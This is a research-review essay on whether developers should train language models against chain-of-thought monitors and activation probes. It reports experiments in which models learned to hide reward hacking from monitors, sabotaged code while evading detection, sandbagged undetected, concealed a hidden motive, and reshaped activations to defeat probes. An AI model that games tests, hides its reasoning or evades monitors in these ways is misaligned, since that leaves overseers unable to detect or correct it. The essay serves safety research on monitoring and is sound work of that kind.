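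## What reasoning monitors and developers' practice show

No frontier developer appears to have reported using a probe's score as a reward in training its main models. The closest evidence from frontier models concerns the chain of thought, which also carries information about how a model reached its answer. Developers have trained against the chain of thought both deliberately and by accident, and some now publish measurements of how much it reveals.

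### Training against a reasoning monitor

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each step becomes part of the text it processes next. A chain-of-thought monitor, usually an LLM judge, reads those steps and flags signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, explains in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that standard architectures can't carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down, so a harmful plan that needs long reasoning should leave traces in the text. Monitors will miss harms that need little reasoning, and the brief warns that very advanced models may learn to hide their intentions.

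In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which shaped the debate. They trained a language model on coding tasks that it could pass by reward hacking, for example by making the unit tests succeed without writing the required function. The reward included the verdict of a monitor that checked the chain of thought for such hacks. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the model learned to hack without making it obvious in its reasoning. Mowshowitz's rule is based on this experiment. Because no gradient passed through the monitor, the experiment also shows that selection through the reward is enough to produce concealment.

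The monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits. Baker and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of pressure on the chain of thought, and acknowledged that giving the monitor the full record would be more natural. Josh Levy, commenting on the paper, argues that the design made concealment the easiest solution, because the model could keep hacking and change only the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

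For example, suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point, a flag subtracts 1 point, and honest attempts pass 30% of the time. A hack that the model describes openly earns 0, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, and a hack that the model doesn't mention earns 1. If the monitor also reads the code and catches 80% of unmentioned hacks, they earn only 0.2 on average, so honest attempts earn the most. The policy might still learn which hacks the monitor misses, as Cundy and Gleave's GRPO policies did with lies.

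Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* gives Levy only partial support. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code while avoiding detection. When they trained against only a monitor that read the finished code, or only one that read both the reasoning and the code, the model used its reasoning to get the flaws past the monitor. When they trained against both monitors at once, reasoning no longer improved the model's success rate unless it also set off the monitor that read it. Because the experiment rewarded sabotage, it shows that evasion was difficult for that model but doesn't show that two monitors would make a model honest.

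Kaufmann and colleagues tried to predict when training on the chain of thought does damage, in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*. They split the reward into a part that depends on the answer a and a part that depends on the reasoning c:

R = R_out(a) + R_cot(c)

The two parts conflict if the reasoning that earns a high R_out gets a low R_cot. This happened in Baker and colleagues' experiment, where the tests rewarded hacking and the monitor penalised the reasoning that led to it. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that conflicting rewards would reduce monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought. They expected unrelated rewards to leave it unchanged and aligned ones to improve it. In their experiments, conflicting rewards did reduce monitorability but were also hard to optimise. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that a reward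 for legible reasoning may be roughly unrelated to most rewards for answers, which would make it safer than a penalty for hacking.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, similarly thinks developers can grade either how a model works or what it achieves, but shouldn't mix the two. He believes that training on results alone produces a lot of reward hacking, but that developers can see it in the chain of thought.

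Hiding the chain of thought from the grader doesn't fully protect it, because the update still changes it. A rollout consists of reasoning followed by an answer, so the gradient in Lambert's update rule has two parts:

∇ log π(c, a | x) = ∇ log π(c | x) + ∇ log π(a | x, c)

Training multiplies the terms for the reasoning and the answer by the same Ψ, so a high score makes the reasoning more likely even if the grader sees only the answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies a resulting problem. Because later tokens depend on earlier ones, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, and training then reinforces that reasoning. This effect is separate from the spread of safe-looking habits described earlier, and the paper proposes a mitigation for each.

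### Reasoning text and activations as training targets

Baker and colleagues' result doesn't transfer directly to probes. One difference is that after training against a frozen probe, developers can easily fit a new one to different data or a different layer. Nanda expects this to work, and the new probe for hard-coded programs in *The Obfuscation Atlas* worked. He is more worried about refitting the probe every 100 steps or so during training, which he expects to produce representations that are hard to probe at all. Unfortunately, he adds, refitting would probably also make the training more effective.

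Developers can give a chain-of-thought monitor new instructions or replace it with a stronger model, but neither change can recover an incriminating step that the text no longer contains. Developers can vary probes more, though nobody knows how much more. A commenter on Nanda's February 2026 post guessed that using a probe only as a reward could be worse than passing gradients through it. He reasoned that the gradients would probably break only that probe, while a habit learned from rewards might generalise to other probes. Nanda replied that he would rather do the research than guess.

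Another difference is that people can read a chain of thought without special tools. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network (reported in Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*). Nobody can read raw activations like this, so training against a probe doesn't directly spoil evidence investigators already rely on. Nanda thinks the chain of thought is clearly useful, whereas researchers haven't yet shown that internals are useful for anything important beyond detecting misuse.

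For reasoning models, though, a probe penalty can also put pressure on the chain of thought. The selection term changes only which texts the policy writes. If the probe reads activations during reasoning, the policy can lower its penalty by reasoning in different words. The developer would then be training on the chain of thought through the probe, even if no grader read it. Wong and colleagues' main experiment couldn't test this because the model answered without a chain of thought.

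Models can also reason without writing any of it down. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once, so long reasoning has to continue through the written steps. In a looped transformer, a block of layers feeds its output back into itself several times before the model writes anything. OpenAI uses this method, also called recurrent depth, in part of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so developers have a strong commercial reason to adopt them.

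Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He still expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder, for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Kokotajlo said other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

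Activations don't have this weakness, because all of a network's computation passes through them. A model can change how it represents a concept so that an old probe fails, but the information it uses must still be somewhere in the activations, even if no one can find it. If more reasoning moves out of the text, probes will become more valuable for training, but developers will also lose more if training with probes makes the activations unreadable.

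*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, published in April 2026, nevertheless argues that developers should probably train on some imperfect measures of good behaviour, possibly including monitors of both kinds. It recommends using several whose errors differ and keeping others for evaluation. It also recommends alternatives to simply penalising misbehaviour. For example, a judge that detects misbehaviour could describe the problem in general terms, and the developer could derive a principle from the description and train the model to reason about that principle. Developers could also fix the task that allowed the hack. The post recommends these methods mainly for reward hacking and careless work. If developers catch a model scheming (pursuing hidden aims through deception), the post says they should probably just not deploy it.

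Kokotajlo replied that he saw no strong reason in principle to train on behaviour but not on the chain of thought. He thinks it is important that developers keep some test and never train on it or anything similar, and he considers the chain of thought the best candidate. Another commenter objected to the exception for everyday problems, arguing that if developers keep correcting a model's reasoning to fix ordinary product faults, they may have no legible evidence left when a model does scheme.

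The post's author replied that such a test may be less essential here than elsewhere in machine learning, noting that parents don't usually leave out some lessons in good behaviour just to test whether the others generalise. The author conceded that the analogy isn't clean. It also doesn't answer the commenter's point that evidence can be lost gradually through many small fixes that each look reasonable.

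### What developers say they do

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers, all else being equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both described hiding the chain of thought from the judges used in alignment training. OpenAI described this in its paper on deliberative alignment, a method for teaching a model to reason about safety rules, and Anthropic's Sam Bowman described it on social media.

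But deliberative alignment also trains on the chain of thought directly in one stage. OpenAI gives a copy of the model the safety rules, has it reason about them, and then fine-tunes the model on that reasoning and the resulting answers. A policy of hiding reasoning from graders therefore doesn't rule out training on it. According to the post, this training is probably fine because the reasoning and the answers both aim at the same good behaviour. Bronson Schoen criticises OpenAI for using the method without having shown that it avoids obfuscation.

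Neither company has always followed even the narrower policy. OpenAI scanned its past training runs and found that some graders had received chains of thought by mistake. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw these findings before publication, and its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the mistake affected 1.5% of rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, a similar error exposed the chain of thought in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases, a smaller technical error near the end of Opus 4.6's training and one involving Opus 4 that seems to have happened because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid such training.

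OpenAI concluded that its mistake probably did little harm. Seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the monitorability score was unaffected. This is the closest thing to a control condition in these disclosures, but OpenAI didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

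Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI, but describes a kind of damage that these checks could miss. Suppose the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, or 15 in every million rollouts overall, and the grader gave only those a lower score. (Redwood's review gives 150 in a million, which doesn't follow from its percentages.) The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while its monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood guesses that the whole run could have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case those rollouts would still contain about 150 million.

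The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed signs of this kind at perhaps 3%, and considered about 80% of the initial concern resolved. OpenAI had run experiments on how much training it takes to change a chain of thought, and all but one involved more affected samples than the training of any released model. But the experiments tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and rare admissions of bad aims might respond differently. The reviewer also thought that training on answers, or on text written by earlier models, could plausibly matter more than the accidental grading.

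The conclusion depends partly on trusting OpenAI. The scale of its reinforcement learning is commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't calculate how much pressure the graders applied. The review says that OpenAI's evidence wouldn't convince a reader who assumed the company had reported selectively. These errors are public only because the two companies looked for them and disclosed them, so a developer that has reported no such error may not have looked.

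### A less monitorable model

In a March 2026 study, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor. It had also tracked the training of o3 and GPT-5.1 and found that monitorability did not fall materially overall, but did decline on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning. OpenAI announced a fall in monitorability when it released Astra, whose model card, as quoted by The Stack, reports "a substantial decrease" compared with previous models.

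OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better able to control what it writes there. OpenAI's measure of that control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra, according to the news site Forkast. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

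OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra did better than Sol on alignment overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, some of this improvement could come from Astra's reasoning being less revealing rather than from better behaviour.

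Astra's decline also can't show what training against a monitor does to a frontier model, because the possible causes include recurrent depth, training on answers, text from earlier models and greater general ability. To separate them, OpenAI would have to train versions of Astra that differ in only one respect, and the safety overview reports no such comparison. The small experiments with probes and monitors are much less realistic, but the researchers could change one condition and repeat the run.

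OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. According to its *How we measure alignment*, the company also tracks flags for misalignment during a training run and uses them in deciding whether to continue or modify the run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

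In MacDermott's terms, this is closer to validating against a detector than to training against one, because the flags inform people's decisions. The difference would shrink if OpenAI repeatedly modified a run until the flags stopped. A developer that acts on what its monitors find can't avoid this entirely, but each round of changes gives it slightly less reason to trust a run with no flags.

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) shows that OpenAI also uses activation probes, in the first of four monitoring layers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the probes flag suspicious activity for closer review, and a random 5% of the activity they don't flag is reviewed too. Frontier reinforcement learning runs skip the probes and go straight to an LLM reviewer. Neither account suggests that OpenAI uses the probes' scores as a reward. But developers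 don't publish their full training recipes, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody does.

Outside bodies can now check some of these claims better. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability evaluations so that other developers can report comparable results, and has added results for several older models to those models' system cards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warned in December that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Shared tests would help detect such a decline but not explain it.

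### How hard it would be to use internals

Nanda doesn't expect frontier developers to train on internals soon. In the post where he called for more research on the subject, he wrote that their training software is highly optimised and would be very hard to change for this purpose. He expects them to do it only if the gain is major and there is serious political will inside the company.

A participant in the discussion disagreed and estimated that the change would take him a few days at most. A probe needs almost no memory or computing power, so he thought it was unlikely to disrupt the rest of the system.

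Nanda partly conceded the point for probes used only as rewards, which he called fairly annoying rather than very annoying to add. Developers could run the probe while the policy writes its rollouts, or pass the finished text through the network again and read the activations. The second option is easier to build but uses more compute. He still expected developers to resist adding probes unless the benefit was significant, because training runs are delicate and failures are expensive. Nanda also thought refitting the probe during training would be very awkward, but the other participant disagreed. According to a separate comment in the discussion, developers' past use of reward models, which are essentially probes on the last layer, suggests that the change is feasible.

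Neither estimate comes from a published attempt on a frontier model. Prasad and colleagues' work supports the lower one, at least for a 12-billion-parameter model, because they used the second option with a frozen copy and needed little compute to calculate the reward. OpenAI's monitoring also shows that a frontier developer can run probes on large amounts of live traffic. Developers may therefore be held back more by the lack of a proven benefit than by the engineering. Schoen expects developers to adopt any technique that is useful enough for capabilities or deployment, unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation.

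## Whether an independent check survives

Many safety researchers want to use interpretability as a final test of whether a finished model is aligned. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discusses this plan in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Developers normally test a model on data they kept out of training, because a model can do well on its training data without learning anything more general. Similarly, if a developer trains a model to lower a probe's score, a low score afterwards shows only that the training worked as designed. A detector kept out of training could show whether the model also became more honest. Goodfire accepts that there is "a real tension" between using interpretability in training and using it as a test.

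### Kokotajlo's rule and the argument over Goodfire

Mowshowitz's rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* allows training only on final outputs, to protect the test used to check the model. Under Daniel Kokotajlo's version, developers must keep some test and never train on it or on "anything remotely similar to it". Rauno Arike, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, treats Kokotajlo's version as the real red line in a July 2026 review, *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*. He wouldn't rule out any training signal in advance, whether from outputs, the chain of thought or activations, as long as developers can still validate the model with measures uncorrelated with that signal.

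Mowshowitz's rule forbids training with a probe, but a developer who does so and tests by reading the chain of thought may still satisfy Kokotajlo's rule. Training on final answers with an LLM judge is allowed under Mowshowitz's rule, but a developer who then evaluates the model with a similar judge breaks Kokotajlo's.

The dispute became commercial in February 2026, when Goodfire published its essay on intentional design and announced $150 million in new funding. The essay criticises "guess-and-check", Goodfire's term for training a model, evaluating it, adjusting the set-up and training again. One critic replied that this loop is among the best assurances that nobody has optimised a model's internals to look good.

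Neel Nanda defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). A commenter replied that critics were objecting instead to Goodfire's apparent plan to sell frontier companies help with training on internals. Nanda thought this would be a poor business plan because there are only about five possible customers, and they would have to do the hard parts themselves, such as fitting the method to their own software and models. He doubted any would pay much more than $25 million. The commenter was relieved but still couldn't see how else investors expected to recoup their investment at a valuation of over $1.2 billion.

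Bronson Schoen argues that, whatever Goodfire plans to do, developers invert the burden of proof when they use a helpful technique until someone shows that it causes obfuscation. His example is that Anthropic at first optimised the chain of thought, and OpenAI then needed a whole paper to argue that such training causes obfuscation. He worries that developers will adopt a technique that appears to solve reward hacking without having a held-out detector they can trust.

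Nanda replied that demonstrating obfuscation is the easy part, and that outsiders could do it even if Goodfire never checked. He thinks critics must also show that the technique fails at its job, or that the interpretability tool it breaks is useful and important. That is a lot to ask before a developer refrains from using a technique on a frontier model, because by waiting it would only go without a training method it has so far managed without, whereas it could lose a test without anyone noticing if using the technique turned out to be a mistake. But the same reasoning favours research on small models, which Nanda was defending and which could supply the evidence Schoen wants.

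Nanda also doubts that interpretability is a reliable test yet. He wrote that he didn't trust any existing lie detector, and that Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards (the reports published with new models) was experimental and didn't carry much weight. If he is right, breaking these tools would do little immediate harm, but developers would also lack a reliable way to check whether training on internals had worked.

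### Cheap tools for training, expensive tools for testing

In Goodfire's essay, Tom McGrath suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools must use little compute because developers run them constantly, whereas a thorough test has to run only once before deployment. He would train with sparse autoencoders and similar tools, and reserve activation oracles and interpretability agents for testing. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and interpretability agents investigate on their own and would be given plenty of time. Most of his optimism comes from how capable he expects these agents to become.

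McGrath admits that the tools may not be different enough. The most successful ones so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, and a model could learn to represent something in a form that none of them can recover. He is therefore more hopeful about flexible tools such as activation oracles, which can express more than a fixed dictionary of features. He calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier training run.

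Testing only once may also be unrealistic. A developer whose model failed would probably change something and train again. If each change responded to what the test had found, repeated attempts would favour models that pass, even though no training run used the test as a reward.

### Two detectors that each miss one case in ten

Suppose a model writes 1,000 deceptive answers, and detectors A and B each miss 10% of them. If B's misses are independent of A's, B catches 90 of the 100 answers that A misses, and only ten go undetected. If B misses exactly the same answers as A, all 100 go undetected. Measuring each detector separately gives the same 10% miss rate in both cases.

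Real detectors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If m is the miss rate of each detector and ρ the correlation between their misses, the share of deceptive answers that escapes both is

m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

With m at 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

Now suppose the developer trains against A and keeps B for testing. In the worst case, training removes every deceptive answer that A catches and makes the others more common, until the model again writes 1,000 deceptive answers, all of which A misses:

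| Correlation between misses | Answers that escape both before training | Answers that B catches after training against A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 900 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 630 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

After training, B's usefulness depends on how often it catches what A misses. Even a correlation of 0.3 between their misses raises B's miss rate on the answers A misses from 10% to 37%.

The developer could instead train against both detectors. If their misses are independent, only ten of the original 1,000 answers would go unpunished, so training would be harder to evade. But if the model learned to write more answers like those ten, neither detector would catch them. A commenter on Arike's review makes a similar point, writing that the real trouble comes when developers use up all their reliable methods by training on every one.

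The calculation assumes that B works as well after training as before. Arike distinguishes shared blind spots from correlation in which optimising against one detector also degrades another. For example, training against A might change the model's activations so that B's miss rate rises from 10% to 50%. Comparing the two detectors' mistakes before training wouldn't reveal this.

Either problem could explain why LLM judges that played no part in training also lost accuracy in Wong and colleagues' programming experiment. Those judges read the same text as the training judge, but reading different inputs doesn't guarantee independence either. *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against* (Joey Yudelson, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which training against an LLM monitor sometimes made a deception probe worse, and training against a probe sometimes made an LLM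 monitor worse, possibly because both depend on what the model writes. A policy that learns new wording to satisfy the LLM monitor also changes the text that produces the activations the probe reads.

### Held-out probes and the model's own words

Researchers have tried held-out probes on models trained against a detector, with mixed results. Wong and colleagues found drift mainly near the layer the training probe read, so a probe at a distant layer might still work. In the hallucination experiment, even the reward probes seemed to rank repairs well on the trained model's activations.

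*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports more worrying results for general lie detectors. General deception probes did badly on hard-coded programs even when the researchers fitted them after training, so a new probe may not be enough unless the developer can fit it to examples of the unwanted behaviour.

The general probes may have failed even though the models concealed nothing. Arike reports that after training, the models called hard-coding acceptable in 45–65% of responses, up from 10–40%. He takes the results to mean that the models had learned to represent reward hacking as honest. If so, even a perfect probe for what a model represents as dishonest would miss reward hacking.

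Gupta and Jenner's *RL-Obfuscation* rewarded models for harmful answers that a probe failed to detect. The researchers then ran identical text through the original and trained models. About 30% of the evasion remained, which must have come from changed activations because the wording was the same. Probes that score each token separately were vulnerable, but probes that use the highest token score or learn which tokens to weight were robust. This is a good reason to choose the more robust designs, but it doesn't show that one of them would catch what another had missed.

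A developer who trains against a probe can also check the model's text. Of the policies in the Atlas that evaded their probes, some defended hard-coding as sound engineering, some submitted a hard-coded program and then admitted that it was a hack, and some filled their answers with noise. Arike thinks a reader could easily spot all three. A more capable model might find wording that gets past both the probe and the reader, and Yudelson's results suggest that training against a probe can also weaken monitors that read the text.

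### Models that describe activations

Each probe tests for one thing, so probes can miss a problem that nobody thought to test for. Activation oracles accept any question a researcher can put into words, such as whether the model has detected that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several and found them unreliable. Simply rewording a question shifted their evaluation scores by up to ten points in either direction. They also produced confident but made-up answers, which are hard to spot because the question itself suggests a plausible answer. The researchers trained them on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

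Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the main subject of their paper, describe activations without a question. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One receives a single list of activations in place of a word and writes a description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

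FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original list of activations, ĥ is its reconstruction, and h̄ is the average of h over many texts. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The score doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. In early experiments without this step, some NLAs started producing garbled text while their scores rose.

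The most demanding test was an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 model that researchers had given a hidden motive. The model exploited supposed errors in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and had learned to conceal this from users. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover why the model behaved this way. Agents that could talk to the model and use an NLA succeeded in some runs without seeing any of the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

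The result depended on some favourable choices. The output of an NLA trained near the middle of the network mentioned reward models, but the output of one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits, such as the chocolate. Agents that could search the model's pretraining data, where the motive came from, did well without an NLA. The grader was Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers had revised its instructions to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, though they checked those instructions against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand.

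Anthropic has also used NLAs on models it planned to release. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined a training example in which the model had to avoid macros (reusable shortcuts in code). It used one anyway and added a variable stating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader and saw the variable as a way to mislead it, although the model's output didn't mention a grader or any intent to mislead.

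Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in ten of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the test in writing.

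The 50-token rule is sensitive to errors in individual descriptions. If one description in 1,000 were wrong, and the errors were independent, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. It flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. On a blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

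NLAs also produce fabricated claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA's output included a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text the model had read. A final test of alignment would need claims about what the model believed, and nobody can check those against the text.

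The compute that NLAs need discourages developers from training against them, which helps McGrath's plan. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each token it analyses, so it is far too slow to run on everything a model writes during training. But a developer could still sample a few tokens from each rollout and use the NLA's descriptions of them in the reward.

Nobody appears to have published a test of activation oracles or NLAs on a model trained against a detector. The model with the hidden motive had learned to conceal it in conversation, but not from a tool that reads its activations. Nanda said he didn't know how probe training affects activation oracles.

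NLAs might do better than an old probe. A developer can train an NLA on the finished model's activations without labels, so ordinary drift shouldn't make it useless, and it may read information that a linear probe can't. But an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, and the descriptions could omit a small pattern that matters for deception while barely lowering the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. If so, an NLA that starts as a copy of that model might miss it too.

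### Frozen and refitted probes

A developer who trains against a probe can freeze it at the start or refit it regularly to the model's latest activations. Refitting helps the probe keep up with representation drift, but it might also destroy the independent check more thoroughly than freezing would.

If the probe is refitted regularly, a change in how the model represents deception evades detection only until the next refit. Training therefore keeps favouring further changes until no new probe can detect deception. Nanda says this puts much more optimisation pressure on "the property of being probeable".

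A network with just two activations, h₁ and h₂, shows what the end of this process could look like. Each is either 1 or −1, and the network represents deception by giving both the same sign. A linear probe computes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b, which gives these values:

| h₁ | h₂ | Meaning | Probe's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | deceptive | b + (w₁ + w₂) |
| −1 | −1 | deceptive | b − (w₁ + w₂) |
| 1 | −1 | honest | b + (w₁ − w₂) |
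| −1 | 1 | honest | b − (w₁ − w₂) |

The deceptive and honest sums are both centred on b. If the four cases are equally common, the AUC is 0.5 whatever weights the developer chooses, so refitting can't help. But the network can still use the information, because |h₁ + h₂| is 2 when it is deceptive and 0 when it is honest. A more flexible probe could also read this, so a developer might hold out a different type of probe as well as a differently trained one. *Toy model of activation obfuscation* reports that, in at least some configurations, a small network learned to defeat linear probes that trained alongside it.

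One commenter on Nanda's post finds it inconsistent that Nanda would risk training against a probe once but would not refit it and continue. The commenter argues that if a new linear probe still works after the model has changed its representation, the model will probably make the same sort of change next time. This could be true for a few rounds, but each refit blocks an evasion that had worked, so the evasions that remain may be increasingly hard for a linear probe to detect.

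In the Atlas, periodically refitting the probe made little difference to how often training produced honest policies or which kinds of evasion appeared. This is some evidence against Nanda's expectation that refitting would make the training more effective. It doesn't settle his worry about readability, because a count of honest policies doesn't measure how well later probes could read the models.

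Nanda is less concerned when no gradient passes through the probe, and he thinks serious damage would then probably also require regular refitting. A developer could avoid most of this risk by running newly labelled text from the policy through a frozen copy of the model and refitting the probe to the copy's activations. The probe would learn to detect new kinds of deceptive wording, and the policy couldn't lower its score by changing its own activations. But every refit would need new labels from people or an LLM judge.

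### When training on internals might be acceptable

Arike concludes that developers can reasonably use internals in training under certain conditions. His argument depends on how the probe's score reaches the model, whether the model has a good honest option, whether drift can corrupt the reward, and whether an independent test remains.

A developer should use the probe's score only as a reward and let no gradient pass through the probe, but this precaution isn't sufficient. Neither Wong and colleagues nor *RL-Obfuscation* passed gradients through the probe, yet activations in both studies still shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score.

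Whether the model can earn a high reward honestly matters at least as much. In the Atlas, strong penalties produced honest policies that passed all the tests as often as policies trained with no incentive to cheat. *RL-Obfuscation* offered no honest way to earn a high reward, which Arike thinks may explain why its models changed their activations more. But developers can't always get an honest policy by raising the penalty, as the collapsed runs in Wong and colleagues' experiment showed. An honest way to earn a high reward may be hard to provide on tasks that a model usually fails when it tries honestly.

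A developer can keep drift out of the reward by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, as Prasad and colleagues did. The developer still has to test the probe again before using it to monitor the trained model.

The requirement for an independent test has the weakest support. Arike argues that it is easier to meet with probes than with chain-of-thought monitors, because developers can vary probes more. But the general probes in the Atlas failed together on hard-coded programs, and Yudelson found that even a probe and a text monitor can affect each other. Arike admits that these correlations are hard to measure and that probes may share some of them.

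The choice of training target could help preserve an independent check. Nanda speculates that training a model to write tidier code would damage later audits less than training it not to cheat, because reward hacking may share representations with deception in general. By Kokotajlo's standard, a probe for untidy code is much less similar to a lie detector than a probe for reward hacking is. This option is limited, however, because developers most need to test for the behaviours they most want to train away.

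A developer could measure the correlation directly by training a copy of the model to deceive without triggering the training detector, then counting how many of its deceptive answers the reserved tests catch. *RL-Obfuscation* already provides a method for this training. The count would correspond to the last column of the table for detectors A and B but, unlike the table's calculation, would include any damage that training had done to B. But it would cover only the kinds of deception that the copy discovered.
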